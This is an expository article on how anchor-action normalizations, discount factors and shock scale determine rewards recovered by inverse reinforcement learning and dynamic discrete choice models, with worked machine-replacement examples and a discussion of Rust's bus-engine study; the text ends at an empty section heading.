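# Anchor actions and econometric normalizations in deep inverse reinforcement learning

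## Why observed choices do not determine a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an agent's reward from a record of its behaviour. The reward is a number attached to each action in each situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a known reward and searches for behaviour that earns as much of it as possible over time. Roboticists use IRL when they can demonstrate a behaviour, such as good driving, but cannot write down what makes it good. Economists work on the same problem under the name of dynamic discrete choice (DDC), usually to predict how people would act under a tax or price that has not been tried. The problem is older than either name. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace it to the engineer Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether a controller's cost function could be recovered from its behaviour.

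Many different rewards lead to exactly the same choices. Econometricians usually deal with this by fixing the payoff of one action in every state beforehand, often at zero. Methods built on neural networks have adopted the same approach and call this action the anchor action. The estimated reward therefore depends on both the data and the analyst's assumption, and it is easy to confuse the two contributions.

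### A record of choices and a model of the chooser

In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) studied how Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at the bus company of Madison, Wisconsin, decided whether to keep or replace each bus's engine. An analyst who has Zurcher's records can see the mileage and the decision, but wants to know the payoff behind the decision, meaning how much Zurcher minded maintaining an old engine and paying for a new one.

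The state s is what both Zurcher and the analyst can see before he decides, here the mileage. The action a is to keep or replace the engine. The transition probability P(s'|s,a) is the chance of moving to state s' after taking a in s. Mileage rises if he keeps the engine and restarts near zero if he replaces it. The reward r(s,a), which economists call flow utility, is the immediate payoff of the action. Here it would be minus the maintenance cost or minus the replacement cost. The discount factor β, between 0 and 1, is the weight on a payoff next period relative to the same payoff now. The choice probability, or policy, π(a|s) is how often the agent takes a in s.

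Models have to work with choice frequencies because people do not choose as consistently as a pure optimizer would. Shum's *Lecture notes* on Rust's article give the example of two engines that have both run 20,000 miles, of which Zurcher replaces one and keeps the other. If the analyst saw everything Zurcher saw, no reward could explain both choices. DDC models therefore add a private random shock to the payoff of each action in each period. Zurcher knows the shocks when he decides (for example, a mechanic's warning or a free bay in the workshop), but the analyst does not.

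Write Q(s,a) for the value of taking action a now and choosing optimally afterwards, leaving out the current shock. The agent takes whichever action has the largest sum of Q-value and shock. If the shocks are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, which economists also call type 1 extreme value, with mean zero and a scale of one, the model reduces to three equations:

π(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ_b exp Q(s,b)

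V(s) = log Σ_b exp Q(s,b)

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β E[V(s') | s,a]

The top line is the softmax (or logit) choice rule, under which actions with higher Q-values are more likely but every action has some chance of being chosen. V(s) is the soft value of a state, meaning the value the agent expects from it before the shocks arrive. The last line, the soft Bellman equation, splits the Q-value into the current payoff and the discounted value of the next state. When the transition probabilities and discount factor are fixed, each reward gives exactly one Q-function that solves these equations, and therefore one set of choice probabilities.

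Machine-learning researchers derived the same equations without any shocks. In maximum-entropy IRL, the agent maximizes reward plus the entropy of its own policy, −Σ π log π, which is zero when the agent always takes the same action and largest when it picks uniformly at random. An agent that chooses probabilities to maximize its average Q-value plus entropy ends up with the softmax, and the maximum is log Σ exp Q. An agent that adds Gumbel shocks to its Q-values and picks the highest also chooses each action with its softmax probability, and the highest value after the shocks is log Σ exp Q on average. Both models therefore have the same recursion for Q. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives the full proof and concludes that no record of states, actions and next states can distinguish the two models.

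The shock and entropy versions still describe people differently. In the shock version, the agent always has a favourite action, and its choices look random only to the observer. In the entropy version, the agent likes to randomize. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that people care about the entropy of their own behaviour at all. The difference does not matter for identification, the question of whether unlimited data would determine a quantity uniquely, so an identification theorem proved in one field also holds in the other.

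### Shaping

Suppose the record is as long as one likes. The share of times the agent took each action in each state then gives π, and the share of times each next state followed gives P. Let β be known as well. Taking logarithms of the softmax rule yields log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), and so for any two actions a and b

log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b).

A perfectly consistent agent's choices show only which action is best, and even a constant reward would be compatible with them because it makes every action optimal. Noisy choices reveal more, since they show how much better one action is than another. But they show this difference in Q-values, which combine present and future payoffs, and they leave the overall level of Q in each state undetermined.

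The gap is easy to exploit. Take any function Φ of the state and define a new reward

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) + Φ(s) − β E[Φ(s') | s,a].

This operation goes by the name of shaping. The claim is that the new Q-function is Q̃(s,a) = Q(s,a) + Φ(s). To check it, note that adding Φ(s) to every Q-value in a state multiplies each term of the sum in V by exp Φ(s), so that Ṽ(s) = V(s) + Φ(s). Put this into the right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation:

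r̃(s,a) + β E[Ṽ(s')] = r(s,a) + Φ(s) − β E[Φ(s')] + β E[V(s')] + β E[Φ(s')] = Q(s,a) + Φ(s).

The equation holds and has only one solution, so this is the solution. In the softmax rule, the factor exp Φ(s) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels and the choice probabilities do not change.

Shaping adds Φ(s) to the agent's reward in state s and subtracts the discounted Φ of the next state. It adds that Φ back in the next period, so over time the shaping terms all cancel except the Φ of the starting state, which no action can alter. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described such transformations in 1999 for agents without shocks or entropy. They and most machine learning researchers write Φ with the opposite sign, which makes no difference because Φ is arbitrary.

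A made-up example with two states shows how far apart the rewards can be. A machine is either new or worn. If the owner keeps it, it is worn next period; if the owner replaces it, it is new next period. Running a new machine costs nothing, running a worn one costs 2, replacement always costs 4, and β is 0.9. Solving the three equations shows that the owner replaces a new machine 7 per cent of the time and a worn one 37 per cent. Each reward in the following table produces exactly those percentages.

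| Reward | Keep, new | Replace, new | Keep, worn | Replace, worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's own | 0 | −4 | −2 | −4 |
| Shaped, with Φ = 0 if new and 4 if worn | −3.6 | −4 | −1.6 | 0 |
| log π(a\|s) | −0.08 | −2.62 | −0.46 | −1.00 |

Under the shaped reward, replacing a worn machine is free and running a new one is expensive. The last row uses the logarithm of the choice probabilities as the reward. As Rawat and Rust point out, this also fits the choices perfectly, and it corresponds to shaping with Φ = −V. The soft value of every state is then zero, so the reward, taken literally, describes an owner who gives no thought to the future.

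Nothing outside the shaping family fits. Combining the softmax rule with the soft Bellman equation gives

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − β E[V(s') | s,a],

and any reward that produces π has to satisfy this with its own V. If two rewards r₁ and r₂ produce the same choice probabilities under the same transitions and discount factor, subtracting one equation from the other removes log π, and what remains is shaping with Φ = V₁ − V₂. Cao and colleagues prove a little more: for every function v of the state there is exactly one reward that yields the observed policy and has v as its soft value. They also offer a count that makes the size of the problem plain. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find. The choice probabilities in each state sum to one, so they supply n(k−1) independent numbers, and n are missing, one per state. The machine has four rewards, two informative frequencies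 and two free numbers, and no lengthening of the record will change that.

Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, proved the econometric form of this result two decades earlier, for two periods and for shocks with any known continuous distribution. They did not express it in terms of shaping. In their version, the analyst must fix the distribution of the shocks, the discount factor, and the agent's present and future preferences for one reference alternative. Only one set of utilities for the remaining alternatives then fits the data, but fixing different values can give another set that fits equally well.

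Magnac and Thesmar show that observed choices determine the differences between payoffs, leaving only the zero point unknown, only when the agent is myopic (β = 0). In the table, the payoff advantage of keeping a new machine over replacing it is 4, 0.4 or 2.54, depending on the row.

### When the ambiguity matters

This ambiguity does not matter to someone who only wants to imitate the owner. Every reward in the family produces the same behaviour in the same environment, and the choice probabilities are enough to copy it.

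Now suppose a supplier offers a machine that never wears out once it is new. No past observation could distinguish the three rewards, but their predictions for this change differ even in direction. Keeping and replacing a new machine both lead back to the new state, so only the present payoffs affect the choice. Under the owner's own reward, the probability of replacing a new machine falls from 7 per cent to 1.8 per cent. The shaped reward predicts a rise to 40 per cent. The log π reward predicts that the probability stays at 7 per cent, as it would after any change in the transitions, because its soft value is zero in every state and the next state therefore has no effect on the choice.

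The proof above depends on the transition probabilities staying the same. The shaping term contains the expected Φ under the old probabilities, and it cancels only against a continuation value computed with those same probabilities. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make this argument for robots: a shaped reward can train a policy well in the environment where it was learned and mislead one elsewhere. Economists regularly face this problem because they build these models to predict behaviour under changed conditions. Rawat and Rust cite work on Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, with little variation over time. Because there was hardly any data on behaviour under low taxes, the researchers estimated preferences under the high tax and computed what the same preferences would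 imply under other rates. Only some predictions of this kind depend on the choice among equivalent rewards, and a later section identifies which.

Observing the owner after the change would help a great deal. Cao and colleagues prove that a reward can be recovered up to an added constant from the behavior of two agents who share it, if their discount factors or transition probabilities differ enough. The constant does not matter here because it changes every payoff by the same amount. Analysts who have only a fixed record from one environment cannot make this comparison, so they have to narrow the family of possible rewards by assumption.

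### Restricting the reward or fixing some of its values

One kind of assumption limits the form of the reward. An econometrician might write maintenance cost as a function of mileage with two or three unknown parameters, which leaves far fewer numbers to estimate. To keep the flexibility of neural networks, Fu and colleagues instead assumed that the reward can depend on the state but not on the action.

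Their method, adversarial IRL (AIRL), trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's transitions from those of a learning policy, while the policy trains to make its transitions pass for the demonstrator's. The classifier works from a score of the form

f(s,a,s') = g(s) + β h(s') − h(s),

where g is meant to capture the reward and h to soak up any shaping. Once the policy matches the demonstrator and the classifier can do no better than guess, the score equals log π(a|s). That, as Kang observes, is no more than the choice frequencies already contained. The adversarial training is a way of estimating them. Whatever selects one reward from the family has to come from the restriction on g.

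When transitions are deterministic, two state-only rewards that explain the same choices differ by Φ(s) − β Φ(s'). Neither reward depends on the action, so this difference must be the same whichever action the agent takes. Φ therefore has the same value at every state the agent can reach from s in one step. Two states are linked if some state leads to both in one step. If chains of these links join all the states, Φ is a constant and the reward is known up to a constant. Fu and colleagues call such an environment decomposable. Cao and colleagues find the condition imprecise about the role of actions, because an environment with random transitions and only one available action can satisfy it even though the agent's behavior there reveals nothing about the reward. For deterministic transitions, they confirm that linking all the states is both necessary and sufficient to identify the reward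 up to a constant.

The argument is weaker when transitions are random, because Φ then needs only the same *expected* value after every action, and a function that varies across states can satisfy that. Cao and colleagues show that the linking condition is again sufficient if each state has as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as it has possible next states. This requirement is hard to meet for an engine whose mileage can grow by many different amounts. Random transitions also create a problem specific to AIRL, because its score includes h at the next state that occurred, while log π does not depend on that state.

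The approach has had some success where its assumptions suit the task. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment by Fu and colleagues in which a simulated four-legged ant loses the use of two legs after training. A policy copied from the demonstrations by a pure imitation method failed completely, but a new policy trained on the AIRL reward learned to crawl. The assumptions suit this task because the goal of moving forward can be expressed through states, whatever the legs are doing.

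A state-only reward cannot represent a replacement cost, because the owner incurs that cost by acting. In the two-state example, keeping leads to a worn machine and replacing leads to a new one, whichever state the machine is in. If the present payoff did not depend on the action, the probability of replacement would therefore be the same in both states. It is 7 per cent in one and 37 per cent in the other, so no state-only reward can reproduce the data. Letting g depend on the action restores the fit, but it also brings back the entire shaping family.

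Econometricians fix some of the reward's values instead of restricting its form. Knowing the payoff of one action in every state supplies n numbers, as many as the choices leave undetermined, and the remaining rewards can then be calculated, as a later section shows. This approach can also be combined with AIRL. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people reading serialized fiction, in which leaving the series is permanent and has a payoff of zero. These conditions allow the payoff of reading on to depend on the action without becoming ambiguous.

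Kang calls the anchor a normalization rather than a restriction because it does not rule out any pattern of choices. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", and it can indeed make predictions wrong. An analyst who wrongly believed that replacing a worn machine was free and that replacing a new one cost 4 would recover the shaped reward in the table. That reward would fit the owner's record exactly, but the analyst would use it to predict that, if machines stopped wearing out, the owner would replace 40 per cent of them every period.

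## Choosing the anchor action, the discount factor and the shock scale

The practice of setting one payoff to zero comes from economists' models of a single decision. In Daniel McFadden's 1973 logit model, the softmax rule applies directly to payoffs because there are no future payoffs to consider. Only differences between payoffs affect choices, since a number added to every payoff in a situation cancels out of the rule. An analyst can therefore set the payoff of not buying to zero by subtracting it from every option's payoff. This doesn't change the predicted choices, even if not buying is worth more to some customers than to others.

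Rust shows that this static model is a special case of the dynamic one in which the agent's action has no effect on the next state. Every action then has the same continuation value, which cancels too. When actions do affect the next state, subtracting one action's payoff from all of them changes behaviour. The machine from the previous section costs nothing to run when new, 2 to run when worn and 4 to replace. Subtracting the payoff of keeping from both actions leaves keeping at zero and puts replacement at −4 for a new machine and −2 for a worn one. An owner with those payoffs would replace new machines 1.6 per cent of the time and worn ones 11 per cent, while the actual owner's rates are 7 and 37 per cent. If keeping has to be zero, the only payoffs that reproduce the actual rates are −2.2 for replacing a new machine and −0.2 for replacing a worn one. Fixing one action's payoff at zero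 in a dynamic model therefore changes the other payoffs by amounts that depend on the transitions and the discount factor.

V. Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller gave the reference action its central role in 1993. As Magnac and Thesmar describe their result, if the distribution of the shocks is known, choice probabilities determine the value of every action relative to one reference action. The log ratio in the previous section is a special case. Hotz and Miller also showed that expected continuation values are easier to compute if some choice leads to a state that the agent never leaves, because they then depend only on next period's payoffs and choice probabilities.

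In a model without an end date, knowing the reference action's payoff in every state supplies both the present and the future preferences that Magnac and Thesmar require. They also found that no anchor is needed to work out how much better it is to take some action now and the reference action next period than to take the reference action both times. Choices determine this difference once the discount factor and the shock distribution are given. For a new machine, keeping now and replacing next period is worth 4 more than replacing both times. The owner's reward, the shaped reward and the log π reward in the earlier table all give this figure, although they differ in every payoff used to calculate it.

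In models of competing firms, the reference action is usually staying out of the market. The analyst then has to know its payoff for every state and every combination of rivals' actions. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) cites Bajari and colleagues (2010), Rust, and Hotz and Miller for normalizations of this general kind.

### What Rust fixed and what he estimated

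Later accounts often present the bus engines as the model case of an anchor. Kang names replacement as the anchor action and describes its payoff, the cost of a new engine, as part of the model specification and not something to estimate. Rust's article differs. With x for mileage since the last replacement, his payoffs before the shocks are

keep: −c(x)

replace: −RC − c(0)

Here c is the monthly operating cost, and RC is the price of a new engine minus the scrap value of the old one. Rust estimates RC and the parameters of c together by maximum likelihood, but he fixes c(0) = 0 because adding a constant to both payoffs at every mileage would not change any choice.

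The two descriptions are compatible if the replacement cost, RC, is the same at every mileage. Rust's normalization gives replacement a payoff of −RC. Adding RC to all payoffs turns replacement into a zero anchor and makes keeping the engine worth RC − c(x), without changing behaviour. RC is then the payoff of keeping an engine with no miles on it. An analyst can therefore treat replacement as an anchor in this model without knowing what an engine costs.

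In Rust's model, keeping an unused engine and replacing it lead to the same future, so RC equals the log odds of keeping at zero miles. For the four groups of buses that Rust pools, the estimate of RC is 9.76, or odds of about 17,000 to 1. This estimate comes from assuming that operating cost is linear in mileage and extrapolating down to zero from the mileages at which Zurcher did replace engines. The choices near zero miles could not have supplied it, because Rust had 8,156 monthly observations and Zurcher replaced no engine in those groups before 121,300 miles.

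### Zero, an unknown constant or a known function

Analysts use the word anchor for three different assumptions about the payoff of the chosen action a₀.

The strictest assumption is that the anchor action's reward, r(s,a₀), is zero in every state. If that is true and the discount factor and shocks are specified correctly, the recovered rewards are the agent's actual rewards.

An analyst may instead believe only that r(s,a₀) equals an unknown constant κ in every state. Rust's replacement cost is an example. Setting r(s,a₀) to zero is then shaping with Φ = −κ/(1−β), which lowers every reward by κ. Only the overall level of the rewards is wrong, and comparisons between actions and between states stay correct. This holds only if the constant applies in every state, including any state the agent enters on exit.

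In the remaining case, r(s,a₀) varies across states but equals a function g(s) that the analyst knows, perhaps from price lists or accounts. econirl's *Identification and Anchors*, a documentation page for software that implements these estimators, gives the identification proof for any known payoff function and treats zero as just the common choice. Hao and colleagues also use a function g(s), but they apply it to an average over actions, as a later section explains. Using g(s) instead of zero makes the mathematics no harder, but the evidence is harder to get because someone has to know g.

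An action cannot serve as an anchor if its payoff varies across states in an unknown way. Setting that payoff to zero anyway shifts the ignored variation into the estimated payoffs of the other actions.

### Judging the candidates

Assigning the anchor action a true payoff of zero is most convincing when that action is not entering a market. A firm that stays out earns nothing there, and the analyst usually wants to measure profit in that market. The assumption weakens if the firm can use its money and staff elsewhere for returns that vary with the state, as they would if the state includes the interest rate. In a game between firms, it also fails for a chain that stays out of one town but has a shop in the next, if that shop loses customers whenever a rival opens in the first town.

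Not buying works well as the anchor action for goods that are consumed at once, such as a cinema ticket. It works less well for durable or storable goods, because its payoff then depends on the model's state variables, such as the age of a car or the stock of washing powder. Someone who does not buy a car today still drives the old one, and someone who does not buy washing powder uses what is in the cupboard.

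"Doing nothing" often has this defect. For Zurcher, doing nothing meant keeping the engine, and Rust wanted to measure the payoff of keeping it, −c(x). An analyst who set that payoff to zero would conclude, as in the machine example, that worn equipment costs nothing to run. Withholding medical treatment has a similar problem if the reward includes the patient's present health, because "no treatment" is then worth less for a sicker patient.

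Leaving for good is an attractive anchor because nothing follows it, so setting its payoff to zero fixes both the present payoff and the continuation value. The zero is reasonable for the readers of serialized fiction in the previous section, but less so for a firm that sells its premises when it closes. Suppose a firm earns 5 per period while open, gets 10 from the sale, and would have to pay 20 to open again. Firms outside the market earn nothing, and β is 0.9. An analyst who sets the payoff of closing to zero will recover a profit of 4 and an opening cost of 11, which reproduce the firm's behaviour exactly. The profit is too low by one period's interest on the sale value (10 × 0.1), and the opening cost is too low by the discounted sale value (10 × 0.9). Although the sale value is constant, ignoring it does more than shift the overall level of payoffs, because firms outside the market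 have nothing to sell.

Replacing a machine is a good anchor if the net cost does not depend on the machine's condition. In Rust's formula the scrap value is a single number. Suppose instead that an engine with x miles fetches S(x), which falls with mileage, and that the analyst still treats the replacement payoff as constant. Shaping with Φ = −S makes that payoff constant, and it changes the payoff of keeping to

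−c(x) − (S(x) − β E[S(x') | x, keep]).

The term in brackets is the scrap value that the engine is expected to lose by the next month, plus interest, but the analyst will report the whole expression, with its sign reversed, as the cost of operating the engine. If resale prices are available, the analyst can avoid this error by using S(x) to build a known function g(s).

### The discount factor

Even with a correct anchor, each discount factor has its own reward, and the choices don't determine which discount factor is right. If the payoff of replacing the machine is fixed at zero, the payoffs of keeping it when new and when worn are 4 and 2 with β = 0.9, 3.35 and 1.35 with β = 0.5, and 2.54 and 0.54 with β = 0. All three pairs produce the same replacement rates, 7 per cent for new machines and 37 per cent for worn ones. Magnac and Thesmar attribute the general point to Charles Manski, who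 proved in 1993 that every dynamic model of this type has a static counterpart that fits the same choices.

Rust's own results show this. When he let operating cost take any value at each of 90 mileage levels, the log-likelihood, where higher means a better fit, was −261.641 for both the myopic model (β = 0) and the forward-looking one (β = 0.9999). When he restricted cost to a linear function of mileage, it was −306.641 for the myopic model and −300.250 for the forward-looking one, and he rejected myopia on that basis. With a cubic cost function, however, the myopic model fits slightly better, at −296.411 against −296.515. The evidence that Zurcher looked ahead therefore depends heavily on the assumption that cost is linear in mileage.

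The evidence against myopia is also weaker than the pooled figures suggest. When the two groups of buses are estimated separately, the test of myopia gives a p-value of 0.029 for the newer buses and 0.053 for the 1975 buses. *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?* (Ferrall 2021) contrasts the 0.053 with Rust's conclusion that the data "clearly reject" myopia, and reports two types of error in the original analysis. According to the summary filed with the paper's replication data, the discrepancy in data processing changes the estimates modestly and leaves the p-values essentially the same.

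An exclusion restriction is an assumption that some feature of the state affects the future but not the present payoff. It gives better evidence about the discount factor than a curve chosen for convenience. Suppose the owner occasionally receives a sturdy new machine, which behaves like an ordinary new one this period but, if kept, will still be new next period. Keeping either machine gives the same present payoff, and replacing either costs the same, so a myopic owner would replace both equally often. The actual owner replaces ordinary new machines 7 per cent of the time and sturdy ones 1.8 per cent, and only concern for the future can explain the gap.

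The size of the gap determines β. The log odds of keeping are 4.00 for the sturdy machine and 2.54 for the ordinary one. The difference, 1.46, must equal β times how much more a new machine is worth than a worn one next period. Replacement has the same payoff and leads to the same state from either, so a new machine is worth log π(replace|worn) − log π(replace|new) = −1.00 + 2.62 = 1.62 more. Therefore β = 1.46/1.62 = 0.90.

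This example is unusually easy because the value difference can be computed without knowing β. In most models the difference depends on β, so the equation is nonlinear and can have several solutions, though in general only finitely many. Rawat and Rust credit Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord (2020) with showing how restrictions on rewards can identify the discount factor if the agent's beliefs about transition probabilities are correct. A second exclusion restriction may rule out spurious solutions. It also makes the model testable, because one discount factor has to satisfy both equations, and if none does, at least one assumption is wrong. Without such restrictions, the model can never be refuted using choices alone.

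Most analysts still assume a value for the discount factor β, according to Rawat and Rust. They also cite Yao and colleagues (2024), who show that observing experts with different planning horizons can identify both rewards and discount factors, but a record of one agent with one horizon cannot.

### The shock scale

The numbers in the examples have had no unit so far. If the shocks have scale α, the softmax rule uses Q/α, and so

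log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = [Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)] / α.

Multiplying every reward and the shock scale by ten does not change any choices. As Rawat and Rust note, an agent with a shock scale close to zero almost always takes the best action, and one with a very large scale chooses nearly at random. An observer who sees very consistent choices cannot tell whether the payoffs are large or the shocks are small. Analysts therefore usually set the shock scale, α, to 1, which makes it the unit for measuring rewards. A replacement cost of 4 is then four times the shock scale, and the shocks have a standard deviation of about 1.28.

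Converting this unit into money requires a payoff difference whose dollar value is known. Rust obtained replacement costs from Zurcher. These averaged $9,499 in labour and parts for the newer buses. With β = 0.9999, the estimate of RC for those buses is 11.73, so one unit is worth about $810. Under the linear cost function, operating cost then rises by about $4 a month for every additional 5,000 miles. With β = 0, the estimate of RC is 8.30 and one unit is worth about $1,145, but the rise in operating cost is about $126. The estimated rise therefore differs by a factor of about thirty on the same data, depending on a discount factor that the choices barely determine.

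The unit also affects the choice of anchor. An anchor payoff of zero needs no conversion, but a known function g(s) taken from a price list is in dollars, and the analyst needs α to convert it before combining it with log choice probabilities. A dollar-valued anchor alone does not determine α, because for every α some set of payoffs for the other actions fits the choices. The analyst also needs another payoff in dollars or some other restriction.

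Setting α to 1 is harmless when all shocks have the same scale. It becomes a substantive assumption when shocks may be larger in some states than in others. Hotz and Miller allowed for this possibility, and Magnac and Thesmar point out that it leaves even more undetermined. The same problem arises when comparing groups. Rust estimates RC at 11.73 for the newer buses and 10.08 for the older ones, but these estimates are in the same unit only if the shocks have the same scale in both groups. When Hao and colleagues transfer rewards to a new environment, they measure them in units of the original environment's scale, so any scale assumed for the new environment has to be relative to the original.

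The Gumbel shape is also an assumption. *Identification of Discrete Choice Dynamic Programming Models with Nonparametric Distribution of Unobservables* notes that economic theory generally does not determine the distribution of the shocks, and derives identification results that leave it flexible. These results still require the analyst to assume a functional form for the payoff of one choice.

### Questions to answer before naming an anchor

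Choices cannot confirm an anchor, as econirl's documentation stresses, so the case for it has to come from knowledge of the setting. An analyst should be able to answer these questions:

- What does the agent receive in the current period from this action, leaving aside everything that follows from it? Many supposed zeros are really statements about the future.
- Do any two states in the data differ in that payoff? If they do, is the difference available from prices, contracts or accounts?
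- If the payoff is an unknown constant, does the same constant apply in every state, including the one the agent enters by leaving?
- If the payoff is not zero, what is its unit, and what information converts that unit into the shock scale?
- What evidence supports the discount factor, and how much do the rewards change under other plausible values?
- Does the agent take this action often enough, in every state that matters, for its probability to be estimated? An action with an obvious payoff is of little use if it hardly ever appears in the record.

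## Computing the reward from choice probabilities and an anchor

Once an analyst has named an anchor action and stated its payoff, the rewards of all other actions follow by calculation. The first section derived

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − β E[V(s') | s,a].

With unlimited data and a given discount factor, the only unknown on the right-hand side is the soft value V, and the anchor's payoff g(s) is enough to determine it. The steps below follow the infinite-horizon proof in Kang's lecture note, with Gumbel shocks of scale 1.

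### Log ratios give differences in value

As the first section showed, log ratios of choice probabilities give differences in Q-values. With the anchor a₀ as the comparison,

log π(a|s) − log π(a₀|s) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a₀).

An owner who keeps a machine 80 per cent of the time and otherwise replaces it must value keeping it more than replacing it by log(0.8/0.2) = 1.386. Economists call this step the Hotz–Miller inversion. The log ratio applies only to Gumbel shocks. *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models* (Hotz and Miller, 1993) proved the general version in the previous section for any known shock distribution that has a density.

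With two actions, each probability of keeping the machine corresponds to one value difference. The owner keeps the machine whenever the shock in favour of replacing is smaller than the value difference in favour of keeping, so a larger value difference means a higher probability of keeping. If the difference between the two shocks were standard normal, for example, a probability of 80 per cent would correspond to a value difference of 0.84. With more actions there is usually no simple formula, but the value differences are still unique.

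The inversion leaves one unknown Q-value in each state. If the analyst can find Q(s,a₀), the log ratios give all the others.

### The anchor value equation

Rearranged, the formula at the start of this section reads

V(s) = r(s,a) − log π(a|s) + β E[V(s') | s,a].

There is one such equation for each action in each state, and nearly all of them contain an unknown reward. The anchor's equation does not, because its reward is g(s):

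V(s) = g(s) − log π(a₀|s) + β E[V(s') | s,a₀].

With n states, these are n linear equations in n unknowns, and they have exactly one solution. Suppose two bounded functions solve them, and let D be their difference. Subtracting one set of equations from the other gives D(s) = β E[D(s') | s,a₀]. The absolute value of an average is at most the largest absolute value among the numbers averaged, so the largest absolute value of D is at most β times itself. Since β is below 1, D must be zero everywhere.

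The term −log π(a₀|s) measures the value of being free to choose the current action. An agent who must take the anchor now but can choose freely from the next period on expects Q(s,a₀), while an agent who can also choose freely now expects V(s). By the softmax rule, V(s) − Q(s,a₀) = −log π(a₀|s). This difference is close to zero if the agent nearly always takes the anchor and large if it hardly ever does.

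The anchor value equation therefore has the same form as the equation for valuing a policy that takes a₀ in every period and collects g(s) − log π(a₀|s) each time. *Deep PQR* (Geng, Nassif and colleagues, 2020) compares it to solving a decision problem with only one available action. The real agent does not always take a₀, but the equation still gives its true value, without using any unknown reward, because the −log π(a₀|s) term adds the value of free choice in each state.

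The anchor value equation also removes the need to guess the rewards. The soft Bellman equation contains log Σ exp Q, which depends on the rewards of all the actions. An analyst who starts from rewards has to guess them, solve the agent's whole decision problem, compare the predicted choices with the observed ones, then revise the guess and repeat. Rust estimated the bus engine model this way. Hotz and Miller note that most studies of the time re-solved the decision problem at every trial value of the parameters, and that the computation this required limited researchers to very simple models. The anchor value equation needs no such search because the choice probabilities already reflect how the agent weighed the actions against each other.

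Two of the assumptions are easy to relax. If the shock scale is α instead of 1, α multiplies every logarithm, as in Geng and colleagues' version. If the shocks have another known distribution, a different function of the choice probabilities replaces −log π(a₀|s). Magnac and Thesmar show how to construct this function.

### Why exactly one reward fits

Substituting the solution for V into the formula at the start of this section gives the reward of every action. No other reward with the same anchor payoff can explain the choices, because it would have to satisfy the same equations.

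The calculated reward explains the choice probabilities. If Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s), then log Σ exp Q equals V(s), as required, because the probabilities in each state sum to one. The reward formula then gives Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β E[V(s') | s,a], which is the soft Bellman equation, and the softmax of Q is π. For the anchor action, the formula gives g(s). This works for any choice probabilities, as long as none is zero, and for any bounded g, so observed choices can never contradict the anchor.

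The equations also show where the analyst's assumption enters. Let r₀ be the reward calculated with the anchor at zero, and let Φ(s) be the expected discounted total of g for someone who starts in s and takes the anchor forever. Because the anchor value equation is linear, a payoff of g instead of zero adds Φ(s) to V(s), and the reward becomes

r(s,a) = r₀(s,a) + Φ(s) − β E[Φ(s') | s,a].

This is again reward shaping. Given the discount factor and the shock distribution, the data determine r₀, and the analyst's assumption about the anchor's payoff, g, enters only through Φ. A mistaken g therefore changes the anchor's reward and also the rewards of the other actions, through the states they lead to.

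The proof still holds if the anchor action differs from state to state, and Kang allows this. An analyst who knows the payoff of one action in some states and of another action in the others can therefore use both as anchors.

### A machine worked through

In this example, a machine is either Good or Worn, and β = 0.9. If the owner keeps a Good machine, it is equally likely to stay Good or become Worn, whereas the machine in the earlier sections always wore out after one period of use. If the owner keeps a Worn machine, it stays Worn. Replacing the machine in either state gives a Good one next period. The owner replaces a Good machine with probability 0.2 and a Worn one with probability 0.5. The anchor is Replace, with a payoff of zero.

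Replace leads to Good from both states, so the anchor value equations are

V(Good) = −log 0.2 + 0.9 V(Good)

V(Worn) = −log 0.5 + 0.9 V(Good).

The top equation contains only V(Good), which is therefore 1.6094/0.1 = 16.094. The other gives V(Worn) = 0.6931 + 14.4849 = 15.178. The rewards for keeping follow:

r(Good, Keep) = log 0.8 + V(Good) − 0.9 [0.5 V(Good) + 0.5 V(Worn)] = −0.2231 + 16.0944 − 14.0726 = 1.799

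r(Worn, Keep) = log 0.5 + V(Worn) − 0.9 V(Worn) = −0.6931 + 15.1781 − 13.6603 = 0.825.

The difference in value between the two machines explains these numbers. A Good machine is worth 16.094 − 15.178 = 0.916 more than a Worn one. The owner of a Worn machine is as likely to keep it as to replace it, even though replacing it brings a machine worth 0.916 more next period. The immediate reward for keeping must therefore be 0.9 × 0.916 = 0.825 higher than for replacing. For a Good machine, the log odds of keeping are 1.386, and keeping carries a 50 per cent risk of losing the same 0.916, so the immediate reward for keeping must be 1.386 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.916 = 1.799 higher than for replacing.

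To confirm the result, put the rewards and the soft values into the soft Bellman equation.

| State | Q(Keep) | Q(Replace) | Probability of replacing | log Σ exp Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 15.871 | 14.485 | 0.2 | 16.094 |
| Worn | 14.485 | 14.485 | 0.5 | 15.178 |

The choice probabilities are the observed ones, and the last column returns the soft values that went in.

Working backwards from a final period, using only the rewards and the transitions, gives the same answer. An owner with one period left would replace Good machines 14 per cent of the time and Worn ones 30 per cent. With two periods left the figures are 19 and 47 per cent, and with three they already round to 20 and 50. The difference between the one-period owner's replacement rates and the actual owner's comes from looking ahead.

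The level of V is harder to interpret. An owner who replaced the machine every period, whatever the shocks, would earn nothing on average, so all of V(Good) = 16.094 is the value of being free to choose, at 1.609 per period forever. A later section repeats the example with other anchors, which change these values and the rewards.

### Anchors that restart or end the process

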